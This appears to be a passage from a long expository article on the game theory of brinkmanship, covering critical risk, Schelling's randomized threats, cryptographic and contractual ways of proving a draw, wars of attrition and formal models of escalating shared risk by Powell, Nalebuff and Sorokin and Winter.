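| 5 | 1 | 10 | 40% |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 55% |

A side with more at stake has a higher critical risk. This is more intuitive than the mixed equilibrium of chicken, in which a driver's own payoffs do not affect how often that driver defies. An increase in L raises the critical risk more than an equal increase in W, which helps explain why governments stake their prestige on a dispute, as Washington did with the Formosa Resolution. As L approaches C, the critical risk approaches 100%. Russell feared this condition, in which losing face seems as bad as annihilation.

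With the same payoffs, the second driver in the steering-wheel example should have swerved once the chance that the wheel was gone exceeded 10%. The threshold is 18% here because yielding always costs L, whereas in the earlier example yielding cost L only if the first driver really could not swerve.

A government can have a high critical risk without being eager for danger. Its leaders may hate raising the risk but hate backing down even more. The theory of brinkmanship also fits such leaders, though Powell points out that critics have often read it as a theory of bold or reckless ones.

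**The critical risk is an upper limit, and a sensible government will usually stop well below it.** The formula assumes that the other side will yield if disaster does not come. If there is only an even chance of that, and the government must otherwise yield itself, then with W = L = 1 and C = 10 the highest acceptable risk falls from 18% to 10%. If the chance is one in ten, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 2%. In one of Powell's numerical examples, a state with a critical risk of 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because going further would make disaster more likely without guaranteeing victory.

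Time matters for the same reason. If a crisis carries a 1% risk of disaster each week, the cumulative risk passes 18% in the twentieth week. A government with a critical risk of 18% would agree at the outset to hold out for 19 weeks only if it were sure that the other side would then give in. In practice each side has to guess how long the other will last, so comparing their critical risks may not be enough to predict the winner. Several analyses of nuclear crises had concluded that the side with the greater resolve would prevail, but Powell's earlier paper, *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), found that this did not always follow once each side had private information.

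## Choosing and proving the odds of a randomized punishment

The side making a threat has to decide how much danger to create. In the seventh chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling worked out the best choice for a threatener who can set the exact odds of punishment and announce them. The result is a fractional threat, which is a threat to punish with a stated probability below one, such as one in five.

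Making a smaller threat than one could is better only because threats can fail or go off by accident. If a threat is certain to work, the threatener will never have to carry it out, so it doesn't matter how terrible it is. Promising too much is wasteful, by contrast, because a promise that works has to be kept. Schelling imagined someone who has a grenade but would have been content with tear gas. This person could scale the danger down by threatening only a small chance of setting off the grenade, but if the victim is going to comply anyway, nothing is lost by threatening to set it off for certain.

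### The smallest threat that works

In Schelling's example, the target can comply or defy, and the threatener can then punish defiance or let it pass.

| What happens | Target's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | 0 | 1 |
| Target defies, threatener lets it pass | 1 | 0 |
| Target defies, threatener punishes | −X | −Y |

Suppose the threatener has somehow bound itself to punish defiance with probability π. As in the territory example, defying is then worth (1 − π) − πX to the target, so the target does better to comply when π is above 1/(1 + X). This threshold is the target's critical risk, written in different units. If X is 4, the threshold is 20%.

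A threat above the floor can still fail because the threatener has misjudged what the target wants, the message doesn't get through, or the target has already committed to defying or is unable to comply. Let P be the chance of failure for any such reason. The threatener then gets 1 with probability 1 − P and an expected payoff of −πY with probability P, so the threat is worth (1 − P) − PπY. This is positive only if π is below (1 − P)/(PY). If Y is 19 and P is 0.1, this ceiling is about 47%.

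| Threatened probability | What the target does | Value to the threatener |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Defies | −1.90 |
| 19% | Defies | −3.61 |
| Just above 20% | Complies nine times in ten | about +0.52 |
| 30% | Complies nine times in ten | +0.33 |
| 50% | Complies nine times in ten | −0.05 |
| 100% | Complies nine times in ten | −1.00 |

Threatening certain punishment works 90% of the time but is still worse than making no threat, which is worth 0. With these payoffs, threatening certain punishment is worth it only if the chance of failure is below 5%. A threat with odds of punishment just above the floor is worth making until the chance of failure reaches about 21%. Beyond that, no threat is worth making.

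The lottery is useful here only because the size of the punishment is fixed. Schelling pointed out that π could equally stand for the fraction of a maximum fine, or of a maximum number of lashes, that the threatener will impose for certain. Someone who can choose a smaller fine does not need a lottery, but nuclear war is much harder to scale down.

**The best threat in the table is right next to the worst one.** At 19% the target defies the threat, and a threatener that keeps its word runs nearly a one-in-five risk of disaster without gaining anything. This danger doesn't appear in Schelling's calculation because he assumed that P does not depend on π. He compared this to a world with two kinds of burglar, where those who steal for money all respond to the same odds and those who steal for fun respond to none. If burglars vary more smoothly, higher odds deter more of them.

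Suppose the threatener knows only that the target's floor is between 10% and 30%, with every value equally likely. A 20% threat, which equals the average floor, is worth −1.64 because it is too small half the time. A 30% threat is worth +0.33. A threatener who is unsure of the target's floor should therefore choose the top of the range.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, found a similar fragility in games where a leader commits first and a follower responds. They proved that in almost all such games, the leader's best commitment is either a single definite action or a lottery that leaves the follower with another reply that is just as good for the follower but hurts the leader. In Schelling's example, a target facing odds of exactly 20% loses nothing by defying, but the threatener then loses 3.8 on average. Setting the odds slightly above 20% guards against this at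 little loss to the threatener.

### Threats that go off by accident

Suppose that the chance of punishing by accident, before the target has had time to comply, is a fixed fraction *a* of π. Leaving other failures aside, the threat is worth 1 − *a*π(1 + Y), so it is worth making only if π is below 1/(*a*(1 + Y)). With Y = 19 and *a* = 0.1, this ceiling is 50%. A threat just above the 20% floor is worth about 0.60, and a threat of certain punishment is again worth −1.0. If *a* is 0.25 or more, the ceiling is no higher than the floor, so no threat is worth making.

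In Schelling's example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who speeds up and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Like the person rocking the boat, the driver cannot make this threat without starting to carry it out. If the car were safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to crash at 60, he would have nothing to threaten with.

Schelling kept the floor at 1/(1 + X) in this case, which is right if the danger stops when the target complies. If the same accident could still happen afterwards, complying would be less attractive. With X = 4 and *a* = 0.1, the floor would rise to about 22%.

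### Patrols and audits

Some punishers have to choose their odds without seeing what the target has done. Suppose a tax office must decide whether to audit a return before it knows whether the return is honest. The payoffs are the same as above, except that auditing an honest taxpayer uses up everything the office gains from honesty. The office gets 0 if it audits nobody, because everyone cheats, and also if it audits everybody, because everyone is honest but the audits use up the gain. If it audits just over 20% of returns, taxpayers are still honest and it gets nearly 0.8.

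Schelling described this kind of randomized commitment in 1960, and computer scientists have since studied it as the Stackelberg mixed strategy. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) stresses that committing to a lottery differs from choosing a commitment by lottery. If the tax office published the names it had drawn for audit, everyone else could safely cheat. A threatener likewise has to keep the result of the draw unknown until the target has decided.

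In 2006 Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a fast way to find the best lottery. For each reply the follower could make, the method finds the leader's best lottery among those that make that reply the follower's best choice. From these lotteries, it then picks the one that is best for the leader. Schelling's calculation is a very small case of this. Bulinski and colleagues list related systems that organisations have used, including ones for airport security in Los Angeles, air marshal scheduling, US Coast Guard patrols and fare inspections on public transport.

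These systems show that organisations can follow a lottery when doing so is easy. A guard loses little by going to whichever terminal the computer picks. Conitzer also cites a proof that, under a mild assumption, the defender's best lottery in such security games is an equilibrium strategy even if the defender cannot commit to it. The defender therefore has no reason to ignore the draw, whereas someone who has threatened mutual disaster has a very strong reason to ignore it.

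Patrols also leave a long public record. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) notes that a follower who sees a limited number of plays can only estimate the leader's odds. Suppose a bluffer threatens a 20% chance of punishment but never punishes anyone. Even an honest threatener would let a single act of defiance pass 80% of the time. Only after 14 defied threats would an honest threatener have less than a 5% chance of having punished no one. Fare inspectors can build up that much evidence in a morning, but no government will get 14 chances to show that its nuclear threats carry the odds it claims.

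### Proving the draw

When the draw calls for punishment, the threatener has to choose between losing 19 and losing nothing, just as it would after an ordinary threat. The lottery makes the threat smaller but no easier to believe. If the target thinks the threatener would obey only half of such draws, the threatener has to announce odds above 40% to exceed the 20% floor. If the target thinks the threatener would obey fewer than a fifth, even a threat of certain punishment fails. This doubt hurts an honest threatener, because a 40% threat is worth only 0.14 to it, compared with 0.52 for a 20% threat the target fully believes.

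A threatener can also cheat less openly by throwing away a bad result and drawing again. *Auditable Blockchain Randomization Tool* (2019), which deals with court procedures and statistical trials, calls this rerandomization. A credible lottery therefore needs proof that the draw was fair and final, and some assurance that the punishment will follow.

| Method | What the target can check | What it has to take on trust |
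|---|---|---|
| Outside randomizer | The threatener did not make the draw | The outsider's honesty, and the threatener's obedience |
| Delegation | Someone more willing to punish is in charge | The odds the delegate will use, and that the threatener cannot overrule it |
| Public random beacon | The odds, and that there was only one draw | The beacon's operator, and the threatener's obedience |
| Verifiable random function | The threatener calculated the result correctly | That the threatener will publish the result and obey it |
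| Smart contract | The rule is fixed and deposited money will move | Everything that happens outside the contract |
| Inspectable program | The odds written in the code | That this program is running and controls the punishment |

Two parties who distrust each other can conduct a random draw together. Each chooses a number and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which fixes the number without revealing it. They then reveal and combine the two numbers. As *Towards reliable and transparent vaccine phase III trials with smart contracts* (2021) explains, one honest party is enough to make the result random. *An authenticated and secure accounting system for international emissions trading* (2020) proposes a similar method for choosing which firms a verifier will check, so that neither the verifier nor the country can steer the choice.

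The method suits emissions checks because a country with something to hide and a verifier want different results, so each has a reason to watch the other. In a threat of mutual disaster, both sides want to avoid the disaster once the target has defied. With the payoffs above, the target would rather have 1 than −4, and the threatener would rather have 0 than −19. They could agree to discard a bad draw, or both refuse to reveal their numbers.

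A public random beacon publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times, so neither side controls the draw. The threatener could announce that it will punish if the last two digits of the first number after noon on Friday are between 00 and 20, which gives odds of 21%. Everyone could then see the result, including allies and voters who might hold the threatener to it, but they would also see that carrying out the punishment was a terrible idea.

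With a verifiable random function, a threatener who holds a secret key can turn an input, such as a date, into a number that nobody else can predict, and prove that the number is correct, without a beacon. Each key and input give only one correct number, so the threatener cannot redraw. But the threatener can calculate the number in advance. If the input were next Monday's date, the threatener would already know whether Monday's draw called for punishment, and could make the threat only when it did not. The input therefore has to include something that nobody knows until the target has defied the threat, such as a beacon number published later.

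The odds can even stay secret. In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) show how a seller can flip a coin with hidden odds and prove to the buyer that the flip followed those odds. The seller fixes the odds and a random number in encrypted form, and the buyer then supplies a second random number that scrambles the first. The seller can also prove chosen facts about the hidden odds, so a threatener could in principle prove that they were above 20% without revealing by how much. The worked examples rely on the difficulty of a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve, though other problems could replace it.

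This method lets the buyer detect cheating by the seller, and others can then punish the seller. In Schelling's example, the threatener would have to lose more than 19 by getting caught, the same condition that Ellsberg's forfeit had to meet.

### Making the punishment happen

The oldest remedy is to have someone else make the draw. Canetti and colleagues recount how Goethe, wanting to learn what a publisher would pay for a poem, left a secret minimum price with his lawyer, who leaked it to the publisher. An outsider who only makes the draw can leak information in the same way, and cannot make the threatener act on the result.

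Delegation hands over the punishment as well. Schelling mentioned proposals to share nuclear weapons with the allies whose resolve was strongest. A delegate who is eager to punish will probably act on a bad draw, but may also act on a good one. The target then has reason to fear punishment but not to believe that the odds are 20%, and the threatener may have created much more danger than it wanted.

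Courts can enforce some lotteries. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) argue in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that almost any outside enforcement requires someone to be able to check afterwards whether the parties kept their word. They argue that public randomness or cryptographic coin flips make this possible for lotteries. Their example is a game of chicken between two countries over a newly ice-free seaway. Instead of sending their navies, the countries write down what they would have done and let agreed lotteries settle the result. If both write "navy", they fight a real war with probability 5/8 and otherwise share the disputed water. Each country's expected loss is then 5.5, compared with 10 from a certain war.

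Both countries gain from this arrangement if they can rely on it. But if the outcome of the draw is war, both would rather not fight, and it is hard to imagine a court ordering them to. Economic models often avoid this problem by assuming enforcement. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), for instance, players can commit publicly to lotteries over payments, but the lottery is part of an enforceable contract from the start.

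A smart contract can carry out a punishment, as long as the punishment is monetary. It is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single user controls. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, describe how players can deposit funds and set in advance how the program will use them in response to others' choices. After that, nobody can change the program, and it moves the money automatically. In their scheme for joint investments, a player can't end up investing more than they deposited.

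That limit is serious for threats. The contract can destroy the threatener's own deposit, but it cannot destroy the target's money unless the target deposits some, which it has no reason to do. The contract is more useful as an automatic version of Ellsberg's forfeit, though someone would still have to tell the program whether the punishment happened. A company threatening a lawsuit might be able to deposit enough to make it prefer suing to losing the money, but no sum would make a government prefer nuclear war.

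The target may also be able to use a contract. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) presents a model in which a single contract gives its owner the advantage of committing first, but when there are two, the terms of the first can depend on the second. A target with the first contract could commit itself to defying anyone who threatens it, which brings back the problem of two drivers throwing out their steering wheels.

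A threatener could instead show the target the program that will decide the punishment, but this can fail when inspecting the program costs money. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) studied a player who can pay to learn the odds in another player's program. In their example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot, which will either share the profit or steal the money. She can inspect the robot first for $2,000. Bob then has a reason to lower the robot's honesty to about 83%, the lowest rate at which Alice would still lend after paying for the inspection. But at that rate she cannot earn back the $2,000, so she does not inspect, and Bob has no reason to send an honest robot. In the only equilibrium, Alice refuses to lend.

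They proved that this kind of inspection never helps when the program acts after seeing the other player's move, as it does in a threat. A threatener would set the odds at the floor, where the target does equally well by complying or defying, so the target would gain nothing by paying to inspect the program. But if the target does not inspect it, the threatener might as well write a program that never punishes. Free inspection would avoid the problem, but Kovařík and colleagues doubt that the cost can fall to zero.

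Letting the target inspect the program can also weaken the threat. Schelling noted that the evidence needed to prove a commitment may help the other side defeat it, and a target that has studied the program may learn how to disable it. Even a target that accepts the code has to be sure that it is connected to the weapons and that nobody can switch it off, as with Schelling's black box or a system of automated nuclear retaliation. By contrast, a crisis that can slip out of control can end in disaster without anyone carrying out the result of a draw, but neither side can set the odds at 20% or know what they are.

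## The war of attrition: chicken played over time

When a crisis can slip out of control, the danger depends on how long it lasts. Either side can end it by giving in, but each would rather wait for the other to do so. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which each side suffers losses or runs risks for as long as it stays in, and the first to quit loses the prize.

### Certain costs and running risks

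The war of attrition model comes from biology. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) studied displays, in which two animals posture at each other and the one that keeps going longer wins. He excluded contests such as deer locking antlers and pushing, because strength settles those. Neither animal in a display gets seriously hurt, but both lose time and energy until one leaves. For example, two birds disputing a territory too small for both delay breeding while the dispute lasts.

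No fixed staying time is stable. If every animal stayed for exactly ten minutes, a mutant that stayed for eleven would always win. If every animal stayed so long that the cost outweighed an even chance of the prize, a mutant that left at once would do better. In the stable strategy, an animal is equally likely to leave at every moment, however long the contest has lasted. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) shows that if the prize is worth *v* and each minute costs *c*, an animal is willing to wait another minute only if its opponent leaves at a rate of at least *c*/*v* per minute. When both leave at exactly that rate, their combined costs equal the value of the prize on average, so neither can expect to gain by competing.

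Maynard Smith found some support in observations of Siamese fighting fish. Their contests varied greatly in length, and eventual winners and losers behaved alike until close to the end.

In other contests, each day of waiting may do little harm but carries some chance of disaster, as when two governments keep their forces on alert. If the disaster never comes, the winner gains W and the loser loses L, however long they waited. Only this kind of contest is brinkmanship. Strikes and delayed budgets mostly belong to the other kind, in which the losses are certain and grow with time.

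### The chance of disaster

Suppose both sides know each other's payoffs and have the same W, L and C. Disaster has a hazard of *h* per day, meaning the chance per day that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Let *k* be the rate per day at which each side concedes. A side will leave the timing of its concession to chance only if waiting a moment longer is worth exactly as much as conceding now. Waiting changes its prospects in two ways:

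- At rate *k* the other side concedes, and the waiting side gets W instead of −L, a gain of W + L.
- At rate *h* disaster strikes, and the waiting side loses C instead of L, an extra loss of C − L.

The two balance when *k*(W + L) = *h*(C − L), so *k* = *h*(C − L)/(W + L).

The contest ends when disaster strikes, at rate *h*, or when either side concedes, at rate *k* each. The chance that disaster comes first is therefore *h*/(*h* + 2*k*). Substituting for *k* makes *h* cancel out, which leaves

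(W + L)/[(W + L) + 2(C − L)].

With W = L = 1 and C = 10, the chance of disaster is 10%, and each side prevails 45% of the time.

| Hazard of disaster per day | Each side's concession rate per day | Average length of contest | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.45% | 100 days | 10% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 10 days | 10% |
| 10% | 45% | 1 day | 10% |

A higher daily risk makes the contest shorter but no more dangerous overall. If each day of waiting becomes ten times as risky, a side will keep waiting only if the other is ten times as likely to concede that day. The contest then lasts a tenth as long, which exactly offsets the higher daily risk. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, show that this also holds when the daily risk changes during the contest. When both sides' stakes are equal and known, their formula gives the same 10%.

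The figure is much higher than the 1% chance of a crash in the single-move game with the same payoffs. This is partly because drivers who both yield in the single-move game get a draw, whereas somebody always loses in a war of attrition. If each driver also lost L when both yielded, the chance of a crash in the single-move game would rise to about 3.3%. The rest of the difference comes from facing the danger repeatedly instead of once.

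Making the disaster worse also helps less than it did in the single-move game. There, raising C from 10 to 100 cut the chance of a crash by a factor of a hundred, so the drivers did better on average. In the war of attrition, it cuts the chance of disaster only from 10% to about 1%, and each side's average payoff stays at −1. The argument that nuclear weapons keep the peace because they are so terrible is therefore weaker in a long crisis, because more destructive weapons make disaster less likely but leave the expected damage the same.

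An average payoff of −1 is the same as the payoff from conceding at the start. A government that could have had a draw, worth 0, should not begin such a contest unless it expects some advantage over its opponent. A government that would otherwise lose L does no worse on average by trying.

The danger does not fade as the crisis goes on. If the contest has lasted 30 days with a 1% risk of disaster each day, it will still last another ten days on average, and the chance that it ends in disaster is still 10%.

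### When speed matters after all

The calculation assumes that both sides can quit at any instant and that quitting ends the danger immediately. If a withdrawal instead takes a day because orders must reach the troops, and the risk continues meanwhile, the concession rate does not change, because the delay shrinks the possible gain and the possible loss from waiting in the same proportion. But disaster can now strike after a side has conceded, and the delay adds much more danger when the daily risk is high. At a hazard of 1% per day, the total chance of disaster rises from 10% to about 11%, and at 10% per day it rises to about 19%. With a one-in-two chance of disaster each day, as in Schelling's example of the black box, it would be 55%.

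Speed also matters if the standoff imposes a guaranteed daily loss as well as a risk. With a hazard of 1% per day, the risk gives each side an expected loss of 0.09 per day, in the units used for W and L. If keeping forces in the field costs another 0.09 per day, each side has twice as much reason to quit, and the chance of disaster falls to about 5%. In this equilibrium, then, a higher daily expense makes a confrontation safer if the daily risk stays the same. Raising the hazard to 10% per day while leaving the expense unchanged brings the chance of disaster back up to about 9%.

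### Who concedes?

The symmetric equilibrium is only one of many. If one side, A, expects the other, B, never to concede, waiting only exposes A to danger, so A should give in at once. If B expects A to give in at once, B should stay. This is an equilibrium with no risk of disaster, and so is the reverse, in which B gives in at once. Subgame perfection does not help to choose between them, because B always has a reason to stay as long as A would also give in at any later moment.

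There is also a continuum of equilibria in between. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) showed that at most one side can have a positive chance of conceding at the start. In a contest like this one, that chance can take any value. If A gives in immediately half the time and both sides otherwise concede at the usual rates, the total chance of disaster is 5%. The theory therefore allows any figure from 0% to 10%, depending on what the two sides expect of each other.

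When the sides have different stakes, the equilibrium in which neither concedes at the start oddly favors the side that values winning less, as it did in the single-move game. Suppose B values winning at 5 instead of 1. To keep B indifferent, A has to concede more slowly, while B's rate does not change. A then prevails 64% of the time and B 21%, and the other 14% of contests end in disaster. Levin finds the same oddity in contests where the cost is certain, and suggests that it may be more realistic for the side that values the prize less to drop out immediately.

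A convention could settle who gives way, as the ownership rule does in the hawk–dove game. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, found that a visible difference between animals, even one with no bearing on the contest, can support an equilibrium in which one group is aggressive and the other usually gives way early.

Real animals may rely on such rules less than the theory allows. In one experiment with speckled wood butterflies, researchers netted the owner of a sunny patch, waited for another male to arrive and then released the original owner. The new owner always won. But *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) reports that later work did not confirm this. An owner that left its patch and came back usually won it back after a contest in the air, and males that had recently met females near a patch persisted for longer. This suggests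 that the males were fighting a war of attrition in which they valued the patch differently, rather than following an arbitrary rule.

### Players who never concede

A small chance that a player will never give in can determine which equilibrium occurs. Nalebuff and Riley supposed that an animal might occasionally become enraged and fight to the death, and showed that even a small probability of this leaves only one equilibrium. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) applies the idea to two bargainers, each of whom may be an obstinate type who insists on a fixed share. An ordinary bargainer can pretend to be obstinate, and nobody can tell until the pretender gives in.

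The same reasoning works for a contest with a running risk. With the original payoffs and a hazard of 1% per day, each side concedes at a rate of 4.5% per day. Stubborn players never concede, so the longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. If that probability starts at 1%, it rises to about 4% after 30 days and 15% after 60. After about 102 days, every ordinary player would have conceded, so a side that is still holding out must be stubborn.

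Both sides have to reach this point on the same day. If A reached it first, an ordinary B would know that waiting was hopeless and would give in at once. But an ordinary A that saw this coming would not concede just before B was due to give in, so A's concession rate could not have stayed steady. The two dates can match only if the side that would get there later has some chance of conceding at the very start, and its reputation for stubbornness jumps if it does not concede then.

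For example, suppose A has a 10% chance of being stubborn and B has a 1% chance. If neither conceded, B would become certain that A is stubborn after about 51 days, and A would become certain that B is stubborn after about 102. In the only equilibrium, B concedes at the start with 90% probability. If B does not, its chance of being stubborn rises to 10%, and the two sides continue as equals. The total chance of disaster falls from about 10% to about 1%.

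**Seeming stubborn helps a player, even one who will probably give in eventually.** An ordinary A gets 0.8 on average in this example, compared with −1 if both sides had the same reputation. That is better than a draw, so A has a reason to start the contest. But A gains only if its reputation is stronger than B's. If B also has a 10% chance of being stubborn, both sides average −1 again and the chance of disaster returns to about 10%.

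Claiming to be stubborn does not help because, as Maynard Smith pointed out, every contestant would say that it would go on for ever. In Abreu and Gul's model, a player builds a reputation for stubbornness by holding out, which in a nuclear crisis means continuing to run the risk. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the laboratory and found that people imitated the stubborn types that the experiment introduced.

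Allowing for stubborn types also corrects the strange prediction about unequal stakes. Suppose again that B values winning at 5 and A at 1, and that each has a 1% chance of being stubborn. A then concedes at the start about 95% of the time, so the side that cares more usually wins. If each side's chance of being stubborn is only 0.01%, A concedes at the start 99.8% of the time, so even a tiny chance of stubbornness can largely determine who wins.

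The solution is also weak because, when the sides have equal stakes, the result depends on the ratio between two small probabilities, and a government has no good way of telling whether its opponent's chance of being stubborn is 1% or 0.1%. The model assumes that both sides know these probabilities and agree on them. If each side believes it has the more stubborn reputation, each will wait for the other to concede at the start, so neither will concede then.

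The method can also fail when each side has private information about how much it values the prize. In *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) proved that, in contests with a certain cost, stubborn types single out one equilibrium only if there is an upper limit to how much a player could value winning. They also object that adding players who fight for ever abandons game theory's usual aim of explaining what rational players do.

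## Formal models of escalating shared risk

A government does not know whether its opponent is one of the few that will never concede, and it also does not know how much an ordinary opponent values the prize. In the models in this section, at least one side has private information about its own stakes, or each step of escalation changes the military balance as well as the risk.

### Private stakes and the neutrality of escalation

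*Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (Nalebuff, 1986) models two sides that escalate until one concedes or disaster strikes. It describes each side by a single number, the difference in payoff between winning and conceding divided by the difference between winning and disaster. In the notation used here, that number is the critical risk, (W + L)/(W + C). Each side knows its own critical risk but only the probability distribution of the other's.

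Nalebuff found that the overall danger does not depend on how much risk each step adds. The same was true of the war of attrition with known payoffs, because in both models a government decides how much total risk to bear, and that determines when or at which step it backs down. A government prepared to bear a 5% risk will hold out for about 51 days if the danger is 0.1% per day, and for about five days if it is 1%.

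Measures such as crisis hotlines, buffer zones and stricter control of launch orders may not make crises safer if they only make each step less risky, because governments may respond by taking more steps. As in the war of attrition with known payoffs, this result holds only if a side can quit at once. Sorokin and Winter accept that such measures may help in other ways, for example by limiting the damage from a disaster.

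Powell (2003) compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The side that bids more wins, but both sides run the amount of risk set by the lower bid, because the crisis ends when the first side quits. A side that knows it will be outbid has no reason to bid. There should therefore be no crisis when everyone knows which side is more resolved, and the danger should be greatest when each side has good reason to believe it is the more resolved. During a crisis, each side takes the other's persistence as a sign of resolve, so two governments that are both close to quitting can each become more convinced that the other will not quit.

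### When the more resolved side loses

Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, analysed a crisis in which the two sides move in turn, each unsure of the other's resolve. He found several ways in which the more resolved side can fail to win such an auction.

The more resolved side can lose because it overestimates its opponent's resolve. Suppose B, the more resolved side, has a critical risk of 18% and A has one of 10%. If B thinks there is a one in ten chance that A will yield, B will accept a risk of at most about 2%. If A thinks there is a nine in ten chance that B will yield, A will accept up to about 9%. When the next step carries a 5% risk, A takes it and B gives in.

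Powell also found that a state may become less likely to prevail as its resolve grows. A small game with invented numbers, much simpler than Powell's, shows how this can happen. A has challenged B over a territory:

- B can give in or resist. Resisting carries an immediate 10% risk of disaster.
- If B resists and no disaster follows, A can back down or push on.
- An ordinary B gives in when A pushes on. A resolute B does not, and A then faces a 50% risk of disaster before it can retreat.

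A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is resolute. For A and for an ordinary B, W = L = 1 and C = 10.

In equilibrium, an ordinary B bluffs by resisting a quarter of the time. If B resists, A then puts the chance that B is resolute at 31%, which makes backing down and pushing on equally good for A. A backs down half the time, which makes bluffing and giving in equally good for an ordinary B.

Suppose that an ordinary B comes to value winning at 5 instead of 1, and A knows this. B's critical risk rises from 18% to 40%. If A still backed down half the time, every ordinary B would bluff, and A would do better to push on. In the new equilibrium, A backs down only one time in six. An ordinary B still bluffs a quarter of the time, because that rate depends on A's payoffs, which haven't changed. But since A backs down less often, an ordinary B's chance of prevailing falls by two thirds. A resolute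 B does worse too, since A pushes on against it more often. This illustrates the finding in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* that some states are more likely to escalate against a more resolved adversary.

The cause is the same as in the mixed equilibrium of chicken, where each driver's payoffs determine how the other behaves. Governments may not randomise so precisely, but more generally, an opponent who knows that B has more to gain from bluffing has more reason to call the bluff.

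Reducing misperception can also destabilise a crisis, according to Powell. In the same game, suppose B is ordinary. If A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is resolute, A would lose about 0.9 on average by challenging, so it leaves the territory alone. If better intelligence lowers A's estimate to 10%, which is closer to the truth, challenging becomes worth slightly more than the status quo. A then challenges, B resists a quarter of the time, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 2.5%.

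Powell also finds that giving a potential challenger a larger stake in the status quo may not make a challenge less likely. Randomising could again explain this. If the challenger is undecided about whether to challenge, how often it does so depends on the defender's payoffs, while a change in the challenger's stake alters how often the defender resists. Another of Powell's results is that severe conflicts of interest produce fewer crises than milder ones. A plausible reason is that each side expects the other to run large risks when much is at stake, which makes starting a crisis less attractive.

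### Knowing one's own stakes

A government may be unsure of its own stakes as well as its opponent's. It may not know the net value of holding a disputed strait, or how voters would react to losing it. Sorokin and Winter ask what happens if both sides learn more about their own stakes without learning anything about each other.

In this model, the payoff is 0 for disaster, 1 for conceding and 1 + θ for prevailing, where θ is a side's private estimate of its extra benefit from winning. In terms of W, L and C, θ equals (W + L)/(C − L), so the usual values W = 1, L = 1 and C = 10 give θ = 2/9.

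Sorokin and Winter measure escalation by accumulated hazard instead of days. The chance of having escaped disaster by the time accumulated hazard reaches *H* is e^−*H*, which is about 90% at *H* = 0.1 and 37% at *H* = 1. With this measure, they do not need to specify how dangerous each day or step is.

Suppose every stake between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The side with the lower stake concedes first, so a rival that is still present when a side with stake *x* is about to quit must have a stake of at least *x*. The equilibrium then follows in three steps:

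1. By waiting a little longer, a side with stake *x* gains *x* if its rival concedes and loses 1 if disaster strikes.
2. The density of rivals with stakes just above *x*, among those who remain, is 1/(1 − *x*). The gain from waiting and the danger balance if the clock advances by *x*/(1 − *x*) for each unit by which the stake rises.
3. Adding up these advances from 0 gives the reading at which a side with stake *x* concedes, −*x* − ln(1 − *x*). Its chance of escaping disaster until then is (1 − *x*)e^*x*.

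| Stake (θ) | Critical risk | Total risk the side is prepared to run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 43% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 75% |

Most sides plan to stop well short of their critical risk, but those with a stake above about 0.72 plan to go beyond it. A side with a stake of 0.9 is prepared to stay until the cumulative risk of disaster reaches 75%, although it would refuse a single gamble with that risk even if surviving it guaranteed victory. It is prepared to stay that long because it expects its rival to quit much sooner, and because danger it has already survived no longer affects its decision. The critical risk is therefore the most that a side will accept all at once, but a side can exceed it by taking many small risks in turn.

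The contest ends when the side with the lower stake quits. The lower of two such stakes has density 2(1 − *x*), so the chance of avoiding disaster is the integral of 2(1 − *x*)²e^*x* from 0 to 1. This equals 4e − 10, or about 87.3%, which leaves a 12.7% chance of disaster. If the stakes are instead spread evenly between 0 and 2, both sides hold out longer and the chance of disaster rises to 20.8%.

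A larger prize can even leave both sides worse off. In another of Sorokin and Winter's examples, stakes range from 0 to 1, and a shift toward higher stakes raises the average from 0.5 to 0.67. The chance of disaster rises from 12.7% to 19.5%, and each side's average payoff falls from 1.155 to 1.120.

Better knowledge of one's own stakes has the opposite effect. The table compares sides that know only the average stake with sides that know their own stake exactly.

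| Range of possible stakes | Chance of disaster if both know only the average | Chance of disaster if each knows its own stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 20.0% | 12.7% |
| 0 to 2 | 33.3% | 20.8% |
| 0 to 10 | 71.4% | 46.7% |

Some sides learn that they have little to gain and quit early, while others learn that they have a lot to gain and hold out longer. On average, each side is still prepared to accumulate as much hazard as before, but the contest ends as soon as one side quits, so the early quitters matter more. With stakes between 0 and 1, for example, the average stake is 0.5, but the lower of two stakes averages only 0.33.

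Sorokin and Winter proved that this holds for any such improvement in both sides' information, provided the sides start out alike and their stakes are independent. Both sides also do better on average. A government could therefore reduce the danger by studying what it really stands to gain, without needing trust or revealing the answer to anyone.

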